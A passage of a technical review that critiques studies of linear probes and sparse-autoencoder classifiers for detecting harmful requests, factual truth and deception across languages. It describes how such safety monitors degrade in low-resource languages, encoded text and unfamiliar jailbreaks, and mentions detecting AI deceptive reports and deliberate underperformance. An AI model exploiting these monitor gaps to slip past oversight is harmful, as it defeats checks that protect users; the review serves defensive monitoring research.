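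Their paper mistakenly describes the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest's contrast set as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts that serve as contrasts. These numbers match the experiment's two classes, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the labels. If the 200 prompts had been safe, the hard condition would have contained no harmful requests.

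The probes in the easy condition may barely measure harmfulness. In Aya, the layer selected for that condition was 3 of 32, where the model has done little processing, and a probe there still scored at least 0.912 in every language. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy English prompts and 0.534 on the hard ones. Many layers probably separated the easy prompts almost perfectly, so the choice of layer 3 may mean little, but the probe's success at such an early layer suggests that the task is superficial.

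However, switching dataset pairs also changes the harmful prompts, from AdvBench's instructions to XSTest's contrasts, and Qwen's probe moves from layer 13 of 28 to layer 23. A model's later layers prepare its output and are more language-specific, so a probe there might transfer worse even if the model represented harm equally well in all languages. Aya gives some evidence against this explanation, because its hard probe used a relatively earlier layer than Qwen's (20 of 32) but had almost the same AUROCs in the low-resource languages. Probing every layer in both conditions would show how much the choice of layer contributes.

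The test prompts were also translations of the probe's training prompts. With 450 examples and several thousand weights, a probe can memorise features of individual requests, and some of these features may remain after translation. This would make transfer look better than it is, so it cannot explain the low scores. The AUROC might be even lower on new requests in Telugu or Swahili.

### Translation quality and token counts

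Poor translation could produce the same pattern as a weak representation, since translation systems also do worse in languages with little text. Balani and Panda used a small version of NLLB, a translation model for about 200 languages. They checked its output by translating the hard prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap in short sequences of characters.

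Amharic had the lowest chrF, at 55.5. Across the nine languages, chrF had a correlation of −0.75 with the drop in Qwen's AUROC, but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. A comparison of three languages with nearly equal chrF is more informative:

| Language | chrF | Drop in Qwen's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
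| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |

The chrF scores are evidence against poor translation as the reason Telugu does so much worse than the other two languages, but chrF may miss the errors that matter here. The safe prompts in XSTest often depend on an English word with two meanings, as in "How to kill a Python process". A translator might choose a verb that applies only to killing living things, which would change the prompt's meaning. Translating it back could still restore the original English sentence and give a perfect chrF score. AdvBench and Alpaca contain few prompts of this kind, so such errors would affect the hard condition far more than the easy one.

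These errors would have to be very common to explain the whole drop. If the English probe would otherwise score 0.997 in Telugu, and a mistranslated safe prompt scores like a harmful one, then each mistranslated prompt contributes 0.5 to the AUROC instead of 0.997. In that case, 41% of the safe prompts would have to be mistranslated to lower the total to 0.791. The same calculation for Amharic gives 88%. A native speaker could check whether error rates are close to these levels by reading a sample of the prompts.

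Aziz and colleagues ran a similar check on PolyRefuse, using sentence embeddings to compare the meaning of the original and back-translated prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity for harmful prompts was 93 to 96 in the high-resource languages other than English and 88 to 94 in the low-resource ones. In every language, it was lower than for harmless prompts. The differences are small, but an average similarity cannot show whether the translation kept the one word that makes a request harmful. Aziz and colleagues note that the check also does not test whether the translations sound natural or whether the harm has the same meaning in another culture.

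Balani and Panda's other control was the average number of tokens per English word, which they call fertility. For Qwen, it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya. Hindi is an exception. Its fertility for Qwen is slightly higher than Amharic's (5.34 compared with 5.16), but its drop was much smaller (0.069 compared with 0.416).

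To separate these influences, they calculated partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing what a third predicts linearly. After they controlled for chrF, resource level had a partial correlation of about 0.70 with the drop in both models. When they also controlled for fertility, the correlation fell to 0.28 for Qwen and 0.42 for Aya, and neither value was significant.

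Nine languages are too few for this kind of analysis. The published p-values after controlling for chrF are 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya, but these match seven degrees of freedom, which is correct for a simple correlation among nine languages. Controlling for one variable leaves six, which gives 0.056 and 0.049. All three low-resource languages also differ from English in several ways, any of which could replace "resource level" in the calculation. The confidence intervals for individual languages reflect only the choice of test prompts. Telugu's interval in Qwen, for example, is 0.666 to 0.899, but it does not account for how the result would change with other English training prompts, another translator or another low-resource language.

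### A missing representation or another direction

The results for hard negatives rule out a shifted threshold as the only problem. An AUROC of 0.561 on Amharic requests is close to chance, so no threshold would make that probe a useful monitor. But Balani and Panda trained every probe on English activations, and a probe trained on Telugu might separate the same prompts well. Their claim that the representation degrades therefore needs to be tested with probes trained in the other languages.

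The previous section's formula for the AUROC of a foreign probe shows how open the question is. Under its assumption of equal noise in all directions, two very different situations would produce the observed result for Telugu:

| Situation | AUROC of a Telugu-trained probe | Cosine with the English probe | AUROC of the English probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, weaker representation | 0.791 | 1 | 0.791 |
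| Intact representation, other direction | 0.997 | 0.29 | 0.791 |

For Amharic, a cosine of 0.06 would be enough to lower the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.561. Balani and Panda have labelled translations of all 450 prompts, so they could train and cross-validate a probe in each language without collecting new data.

The English probe may also detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the prompt is harmful, in which case it would do badly in languages where the model rarely refuses. Balani and Panda read the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the formatting that opens the assistant's reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it.

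The refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues fit this explanation. Seven of the nine languages appear in both studies of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Hard-negative AUROC | Harmful PolyRefuse requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.993 | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 0.990 | 85.7% |
| Mandarin | 0.964 | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 0.961 | 82.5% |
| Hindi | 0.931 | 66.3% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 22.9% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 4.4% |

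The two columns follow almost the same order. Both could depend on how well the model understands each language, so the match does not prove that the probe detects refusal. Repeating the test at the last token of the user's own text, or comparing refused and answered requests within one language, would help show whether the probe detects refusal or language understanding.

### African languages and culturally adapted prompts

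Careless translation is a less likely explanation for the near-perpendicular directions that Oppong and colleagues found in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took their harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should not answer. Native speakers corrected the Google Translate versions, then adapted them to the local culture.

The adaptation itself had a small but fairly consistent effect. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts, as a percentage of the English gap, was smaller for adapted prompts than for literal translations in 10 of the 12 combinations of language and model, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. Literal translation alone removed more than 90% of the English gap in every combination except Swahili in Llama.

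When Oppong and colleagues projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variance in the English data, prompts in Twi, Hausa and Amharic mostly formed separate, compact clusters instead of overlapping with the unsafe English prompts. They take this as evidence that the geometry of safety is mostly specific to each language. But a language offset alone would produce the same clusters, because it shifts all of a language's prompts, safe and unsafe, together. The small projections onto the English direction are better evidence, because they are calculated after subtracting the average activation of each language's safe prompts, which removes the offset.

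These results seem to conflict with the AUROCs above 0.97 that Balani and Panda's easy probes reached in Amharic and Swahili on Qwen. The datasets are one likely cause, because AdvBench and Alpaca differ in ways that translation preserves. The measures also differ. If the English classes are 20 standard deviations apart along the English direction, keeping 5% of that gap leaves 1 standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. A small percentage of the gap can therefore be enough to rank prompts usefully, but only computing the AUROC on the same prompts would show whether it is.

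Oppong and colleagues argue that because English probes work well on English prompts, the failures must come from a faulty mapping between languages, not a missing safety boundary. But success in English shows only that the model separates the classes in English. Showing that the Hausa activations also contain the distinction would take a probe trained on Hausa.

### Parallel directions and overlapping classes

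Some earlier evidence suggested that directions are the same in all languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) summarises the PolyRefuse study as finding roughly parallel directions from harmless to harmful requests across its languages, but often poor separation between the two classes outside English. In terms of the decomposition, the concept would keep its direction but lose strength. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova translated the dataset into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B.

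Only the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one. The directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially from it. At layer 30, the layer chosen for English, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. Belarusian has fewer native speakers than Tajik, but it is closely related to Russian, which has plenty of text and uses the same alphabet. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but is written in Cyrillic instead of the Arabic script. Similarity to a better-resourced language may help more when the two languages also share a script, but these are too few languages to establish this.

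Ivanova measured how far the harmful and harmless activations form separate groups with the silhouette score. For each text, it compares the average distance *a* to texts of the same class with the average distance *b* to texts of the other class:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir.

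A linear probe can still separate the classes despite these low silhouette scores, because it can ignore variation in all directions but one, whereas the silhouette score counts variation in every direction. Suppose that activations within each class vary independently in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the class means are 5 apart. Two texts of the same class are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and two of different classes √225 = 15, so the silhouette score is about 0.06. A linear probe along the line between the means would have an AUROC above 0.999.

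Ivanova also compared the directions at other layers. The cosine with English was highest at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and about layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. This suggests that a probe at layer 30 could miss information that lines up with English at other layers. The evidence is tentative because the comparison covers many layers and five token positions, so the highest cosine would exceed the typical one even by chance. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the translations, but is not a native speaker of the three languages and is least confident in the Bashkir translations.

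### Factual claims: the same information in another orientation

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Muhammad Ahmad and colleagues tested eight models on 1,500 factual claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They measured each model's own judgement by comparing the scores it gives to "TRUE" and "FALSE" as its next token. They also trained a separate linear probe in each language on half of the claims, a step missing from the work on harm.

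| Average AUROC on held-out claims | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Probe trained in the same language | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |

The models' judgements show a gap of 0.046 between English and other languages. The probes show a gap of 0.026, which suggests that the representation is slightly weaker outside English. The other 0.021 arises because the models' final step makes worse use of what the activations contain. (The differences were calculated from unrounded values, so the two parts don't sum exactly to 0.046.) In Arabic, Llama-3B's own judgement had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing, while a probe on its activations reached 0.871.

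The model's final step compares the activation with a fixed direction, just as an English probe does, so it can fail for the same reason. Ahmad and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the model's final step uses only the first number. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates these classes, but the first is 4 or 6 for both. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and then rotating by 90° clockwise moves the true and false claims to the same points as in English, so the first number separates them again.

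Their method, RoSh, applies this correction to real activations:

**x**′ = (**x** − **μ**_L)**R** + **μ**_en

Here **μ**_L and **μ**_en are the average activations in the other language and in English. The matrix **R** is the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings the activations of 750 claims as close as possible to those of their English versions. The truth labels help choose the layers, up to three for each language, but do not affect **R** or the averages. The rest of the model then processes the corrected activations as usual.

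The correction raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859 and closed 75% of the gap with English on average across models. In Llama-3B, the AUROC for Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Because a rotation and a shift can be undone exactly, they neither add nor remove information about the claims. The gain must therefore come from information that was already in the activations but had the wrong orientation for the rest of the model.

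Controls support this interpretation. In those runs, the average was 0.820 without a correction and 0.853 with RoSh. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers matched claims with the wrong translations before fitting the rotation, and to 0.658 with a random rotation. A linear map not restricted to rotations scored 0.786, because 750 examples are too few to fit its many parameters reliably.

The rotation alone produced 74% of the gain, and the shift alone 43%. If a probe read the corrected activations directly, the shift would change only the threshold, and only the rotation could change the ranking. In RoSh, the shift also improves the ranking because the activations pass through later non-linear layers.

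RoSh helped less in Arabic, where DeepSeek-67B improved only from 0.642 to 0.658 and Mistral-7B from 0.585 to 0.674. Either the Arabic representation is weaker in these models or a single rotation describes it poorly. None of the eight languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Twi.

Part of the representational loss of 0.026 may also come from the text. The claims were made by filling in templates automatically, so a Polish country name keeps its dictionary form even where the grammar requires a different ending, which may make some claims harder to process. Almost three quarters of the claims also concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. A probe trained on half of them could learn which places appear more often in true claims, which would exaggerate its advantage over the model's own judgement.

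Language may affect error detection less than it affects whether a model knows the answer. According to Balani and Panda, *Do LLM Hallucination Detectors Suffer from Low-Resource Effect?* (Datta and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors of false or invented answers degrade far less in low-resource languages than the models' task accuracy does. A model that doesn't know a fact in Swahili can still have activations that reflect its uncertainty. The finding would be evidence of transfer between languages only if the detectors were trained in one language and tested in another.

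### Language proficiency and the confusion of language with source

Some multilingual tests change so much besides the language that it is hard to tell whether the change of language caused a failure. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to estimate how well the writer of a text knows the language. They used 6,049 texts by learners of seven languages, labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). The activations came from seven embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

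They measured agreement with the human labels by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error after shuffling the predictions)

The score measures errors by how many levels a prediction is off, with the two highest levels combined. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than random pairing. The average over all probes was 0.587 when training and test texts came from the same nine collections, and 0.379 when the researchers held out a whole collection. The paper gives the loss as 37.9%, but these averages imply 35.4%. A classifier that used only the length of texts, sentences and words fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

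Most of the advantage may have come from recognising the collection. In the Italian collection, 96% of the texts are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections 76% are at B2 or above. A probe can exploit this by detecting the language, essay topic or type of exam, without measuring proficiency. Holding out a collection removes this benefit, but it changes all these properties at once, along with the learners' first languages and the rating method. Two of the nine collections are in English and two in Portuguese, so in four of the nine tests the probe had already been trained on other texts in the same language as the held-out collection. The study therefore measures transfer between sources more than transfer between languages.

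Kappa makes the cause harder to find, because it falls even when a probe ranks texts perfectly but places them all too high. If a probe overestimates every text by exactly one level, kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71 on a collection with equal numbers of texts at A1, A2, B1 and B2, but 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 on a collection split equally between B1 and B2. Rank correlations for each held-out collection would show whether the probes ranked the texts wrongly or only placed them at the wrong levels. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report that the predictions spread out towards a uniform distribution on unseen collections, which suggests that the errors are more than a constant shift.

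### Which explanation fits each result

The table sets these results against the two measurements needed for a diagnosis. A dash means that the study supplies no such measurement.

| Property and languages | Probe or direction from other data | Probe trained on the target language | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, easy negatives, 23 languages | AUROC mostly above 0.85 | – | Threshold has moved, with some loss of separation |
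| Harm, hard negatives, high- and medium-resource languages | AUROC 0.93 to 0.995 | – | Good transfer of the ranking |
| Harm, hard negatives, Telugu, Swahili and Amharic | AUROC 0.55 to 0.80 | – | Another direction or missing information |
| Harm, four African languages | Directions mostly near-perpendicular to English | – | Another direction or missing information |
| Harm, Bashkir and Tajik | Directions diverge at the English layer | – | Another direction, perhaps readable at another layer |
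| Factual claims, seven languages | Model's own judgement, AUROC 0.823 | AUROC 0.910 | Mainly another direction, with a slightly weaker representation |
| Learner proficiency, nine collections | Kappa 0.379 | Kappa 0.587 when training includes every collection | Undecided, because language and source change together |

Only the study of factual claims used a separate probe for each target language, and those probes could still detect most of the information after the change of language. The failures on harmful requests in Telugu and Swahili may therefore also occur because the information is encoded along a different direction from the English one, but the factual study covered better-resourced languages and an easier kind of text. Amharic is the most likely case of missing information, since English-trained probes were near chance on it in both models and it is poorly tokenised.

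Developers can reasonably expect a probe trained in English to rank harmful French and Spanish requests well, at least against harmless requests like those in XSTest. They still have to test each model separately, because a language can align with English in one model but not in another, as Swahili did.

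## Sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations

The probes in the previous sections take raw activations as input, so the single direction each one learns can mix a concept with surface cues and language-specific components. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose each activation into features, then training the probe on how strongly each feature is active. If each feature stood for one concept, a probe that used only the relevant features should keep working when the format or language changes. An early experiment at Anthropic gave this idea some support, but most later tests found little or no advantage over probes on raw activations.

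### From an activation to a sparse classifier

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates the strength of each feature *i* from an activation **x**:

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **e**ᵢ·**x** + cᵢ)

The decoder uses these strengths in the weighted sum of feature directions **v**ᵢ given earlier, which produces the reconstruction **x̂**. Each direction has length 1. In the original design, training adjusts all these vectors and constants to minimise the average of

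‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**)

over the activations from a large collection of unlabelled text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second favours explaining each activation with few, weak features. Researchers describe an SAE by its width, which is the number of features, and its L0, which is the average number active on a token.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose a concept is present with strength *a* along **v**ᵢ and no other feature overlaps with it. The value of fᵢ that minimises (a − fᵢ)² + λfᵢ is a − λ/2, or zero if *a* is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a strength of 5 becomes 4 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. A linear probe on the raw activations could rank a text with strength 0.8 above one with strength 0, but a probe on this feature could not. Newer designs reduce the distortion, for example by keeping only the strongest features, but they still discard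 weak ones.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression on the feature strengths, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, α Σᵢ|wᵢ|. This L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so features that contribute little get a weight of exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty, on the squared weights, pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many weights small but nonzero.

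A sparse classifier on SAE features transfers better than an ordinary probe only if the concept is the best predictor in the source data, or if someone removes the surface cue. Suppose an SAE recovered the two dimensions of the earlier example exactly, one for the concept and one for the cue. On the training distribution, the cue alone has an AUROC above 0.999 and the concept alone 0.92, so a classifier limited to one feature would use the cue. If the cue disappeared in new data, that classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe, which mixes both.

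### Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tested feature classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they present the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. The feature classifiers used an L1 penalty and the raw-activation classifiers an L2 penalty, and both used the model's middle layer.

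The results depended on pooling. In a small 18-layer model, taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt made the feature classifier as good as, or slightly better than, the raw-activation classifier on synthetic prompts. On human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum. In the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, with a one-million-feature SAE, max-pooled features did best on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on human-written ones.

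The strongest result for features came from a synthetic set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded in formats such as base64. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the original English version. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the mean scores of the two classes were 2.5 standard deviations apart for features and 1.8 for raw activations.

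The difference is large, but it concerns one concept and one set that mixes languages with encodings. An AUROC over such a mixture is also lowered by differences in offset between languages, as the invented example in the first section showed. The raw-activation classifier may therefore have ranked Korean prompts well among themselves and done worse only because their scores were higher or lower than those of Hebrew prompts. Separate AUROCs for each language and encoding would show whether this happened.

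The training data for the SAE behind the 0.96 result also included a very large share of biology text. Adding such text improved the feature classifier on every dataset except the human-written one. A developer who wanted the same benefit for fraud or cyberattacks might need to train a new SAE for each subject, whereas a raw-activation probe needs only labelled examples.

### A surface cue that survived translation

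An advantage of feature classifiers is that researchers can look up the texts on which each heavily weighted feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and headings. It was active in 10 to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so it helped the classifier there despite being unrelated to biological danger. Irrelevant wording could therefore change the output of both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier.

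The translated and encoded set was one of those three. When the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on that set too, but stayed about the same on human-written prompts. So part of the feature classifier's success across languages probably came from the formatting cue. As with translations of AdvBench and Alpaca, good transfer to this set can't show whether a feature represents danger or a cue that survives translation.

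### English-trained toxicity classifiers in four other languages

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between individual languages, using toxic and non-toxic text in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and added up each feature's strength over all tokens. They then set totals above 1 to 1 and all others to 0. In principle, this helps when a concept is weaker in one language, because a feature with a total of 5 in English and 3 in Russian counts the same in both.

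The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the 9-billion-parameter base model. The last column shows how much the 20 most important features of the English classifier overlap with those of the classifier trained in the target language. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the same language | Overlap of top features |
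|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

An overlap of 0.237 means about 8 shared features out of 20, and 0.061 means about 2. The English classifier did better in languages with more overlap, and the order was the same in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Four languages are too few to establish the relationship, but we would expect it if many of the important features worked in only one language. F1 depends on the threshold, so these scores do not show how much of the loss came from worse ranking of examples.

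However, language may not be the main cause of the loss. When Gallifant and colleagues repeated the experiment with the texts translated into English, the scores barely changed, at 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese. The datasets may instead differ in their topics or in what their annotators considered toxic, or the translation may have softened the insults.

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that SAE features outperform raw activations, but their average scores on the multilingual task hardly support this. At layer 20 of the base model, features averaged 0.794 and raw activations 0.792. Across three layers and two versions of the model, the averages never differed by more than 0.014, and raw activations sometimes scored higher. In another comparison, features scored 0.85 to 0.90 and raw activations 0.80 to 0.85. But the features came from every token and the raw activations only from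 the last, so the difference in pooling could explain that gap.

### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks, mainly on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each task, they selected the SAE features (usually 16 or 128) whose average strength at the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on these with an L1 penalty.

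They then asked whether a researcher with access to feature probes would do better than one without. For each task, the imaginary researcher picked the method with the best validation score and applied it to the test set. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked a feature probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without access to feature probes. Feature probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. With wrong training labels, feature probes had no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression on raw activations.

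Eight of the tasks had test sets that differed from the training data. Three changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tests. Raw-activation probes generally did better than feature probes on these sets.

In one of the language tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A developer relying on a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have expected the feature to work in French.

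A feature also can't rank the texts on which it is inactive, because they all score zero. If it is inactive on every negative text and active on a share *p* of the positive ones, the AUROC is 0.5 + *p*/2. An AUROC of 0.64 would then mean that the feature was active on 28% of the positive French texts. A new threshold couldn't separate the other 72% from the negatives.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Anthropic had found an advantage. They suspected the baseline, because Bricken and colleagues had applied maximum pooling to each coordinate of the raw activations. That makes sense for features, which are meant to stand for something individually, but not for coordinates that have no meaning on their own. On 60 of the datasets, they compared several pairings of feature probes with raw-activation probes:

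| Feature probes | Raw-activation probes | Tasks won by feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Best of last token and maximum | Best of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

The first figure comes from the main experiments. Much of the apparent advantage of features in the second row disappeared when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that features repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline. The tests do not rule out an advantage on Anthropic's task, since its dataset was unavailable and could be among the few on which features do better.

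### Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind informally reported results on a task closer to Anthropic's, detecting harmful requests inside unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe restricted to a few features to be less able to pick up minor surface cues.

The 4,046 training prompts were built from harmful prompts in HarmBench and harmless ones in Alpaca. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreak text added, and others were turned into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts, drawn from AdvBench, other chat prompts and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Its jailbreaks and harmless tasks did not occur in training.

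Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the shifted prompts. No probe on a single SAE feature could fit even the training data, which suggests that the SAE had no feature for harmful intent as the datasets define it. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the shifted ones. A combination of 20 narrower features can match the datasets' definition on familiar prompts and fail to match it on others.

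The comparison slightly favoured raw activations because the researchers had used SAE features to find formatting differences between the source datasets, then removed those differences before training the final probes. The raw-activation probes might otherwise have relied on them. The team still considered the gap large enough, together with negative results from other projects, to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

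### Missing information and too many features

A feature probe can fail either because it uses too few features or because the SAE has lost the relevant information. To tell which, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, with no limit on the number of features. This probe also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations when the prompts changed, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

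Bricken and colleagues had also trained a classifier on only the residual **x** − **x̂**, and it did about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. The residual can contain a concept even if the SAE has captured it. In the earlier calculation, the penalty reduced a strength of 5 to 4, leaving a strength of 1 along the same direction in the residual. Bricken and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it.

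An SAE's training data may also differ from the probe's. Smith and colleagues started with SAEs trained on ordinary text, not on conversations with a model. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap between probes on SAE features and probes on raw activations. In Anthropic's experiments, feature classifiers improved when the prompts had the same markers for user and assistant as the text used to train the model and the SAE.

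Better reconstruction may not solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many known features SAEs could recover from artificial data. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well with mostly wrong features. It also fits a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues of eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, in which newer designs made slightly better probes but the trend was not statistically significant.

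*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the SAE's encoder, which calculates all the feature strengths in one step. It favours sparse coding, which searches separately for the few features that best explain each new activation. In a toy example with three concepts, the training data paired the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even an SAE trained with the correct strengths failed on the missing combination, while sparse coding recovered all three concepts. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. A harmful request in Swahili could be such a combination if the training data contained Swahili text and harmful English requests but no harmful Swahili requests. However, a toy example can't show that this happens in language models.

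Maximum pooling creates a different problem because it gives the classifier many more features to fit. One SAE tested by Kantamneni and colleagues averaged 114 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt could activate up to 11,400 different features. Bricken and colleagues estimate that maximum pooling gives a classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token. They suggest that overfitting may explain why using the last token worked better on human-written prompts.

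Pooling over all tokens also makes features correlate with prompt length even when they have nothing to do with it. A feature with a 1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, is active at least once in 18% of 20-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts. If harmful training prompts are longer than harmless ones, thousands of irrelevant features will appear to predict harm.

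### Finding cues and choosing features by their meaning

SAE features have been more useful for finding surface cues than for making probes transfer. Using these features, Smith and colleagues noticed that prompts from one source dataset were more likely to end in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in their dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

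This work doesn't require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too scored punctuation highest. SAEs have a practical advantage because public databases already describe many of their features, and because a sparse probe separates several cues that an ordinary probe combines in one score.

Once researchers know what the features respond to, they can remove the irrelevant ones by hand. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in response to the Google DeepMind results that this would be a fairer test of SAEs. Even with a perfect SAE, he wrote, sparse probes might not transfer substantially better than ordinary ones. The earlier two-dimensional example supports him. The sparse classifier relied on the cue even though the decomposition was perfect, because an L1 penalty selects features by how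 well they fit the training data, not by what they mean. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a version of this test. They had a language model rank a probe's eight main features by relevance, then kept only the most relevant. On two of the shifted datasets, including the French "living room" task, AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data changed. Removing irrelevant features can't help much when the relevant one is inactive in French.

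Selection by meaning worked better in a 2026 experiment that used principal components instead of SAE features. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, calculated the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-play scenarios involving deception. For each component, a language model read the eight highest- and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the difference and rated how likely it was to apply to other situations. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in both of two runs and trained a probe on them, using only the role-play data. For comparison, they also chose components with the help of labelled target examples:

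| Target dataset | All dimensions | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on deliberate underperformance. Using the 19 components with the most variance worked much worse on both, so the benefit did not come simply from using fewer dimensions. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874 and the choice of components made little difference.

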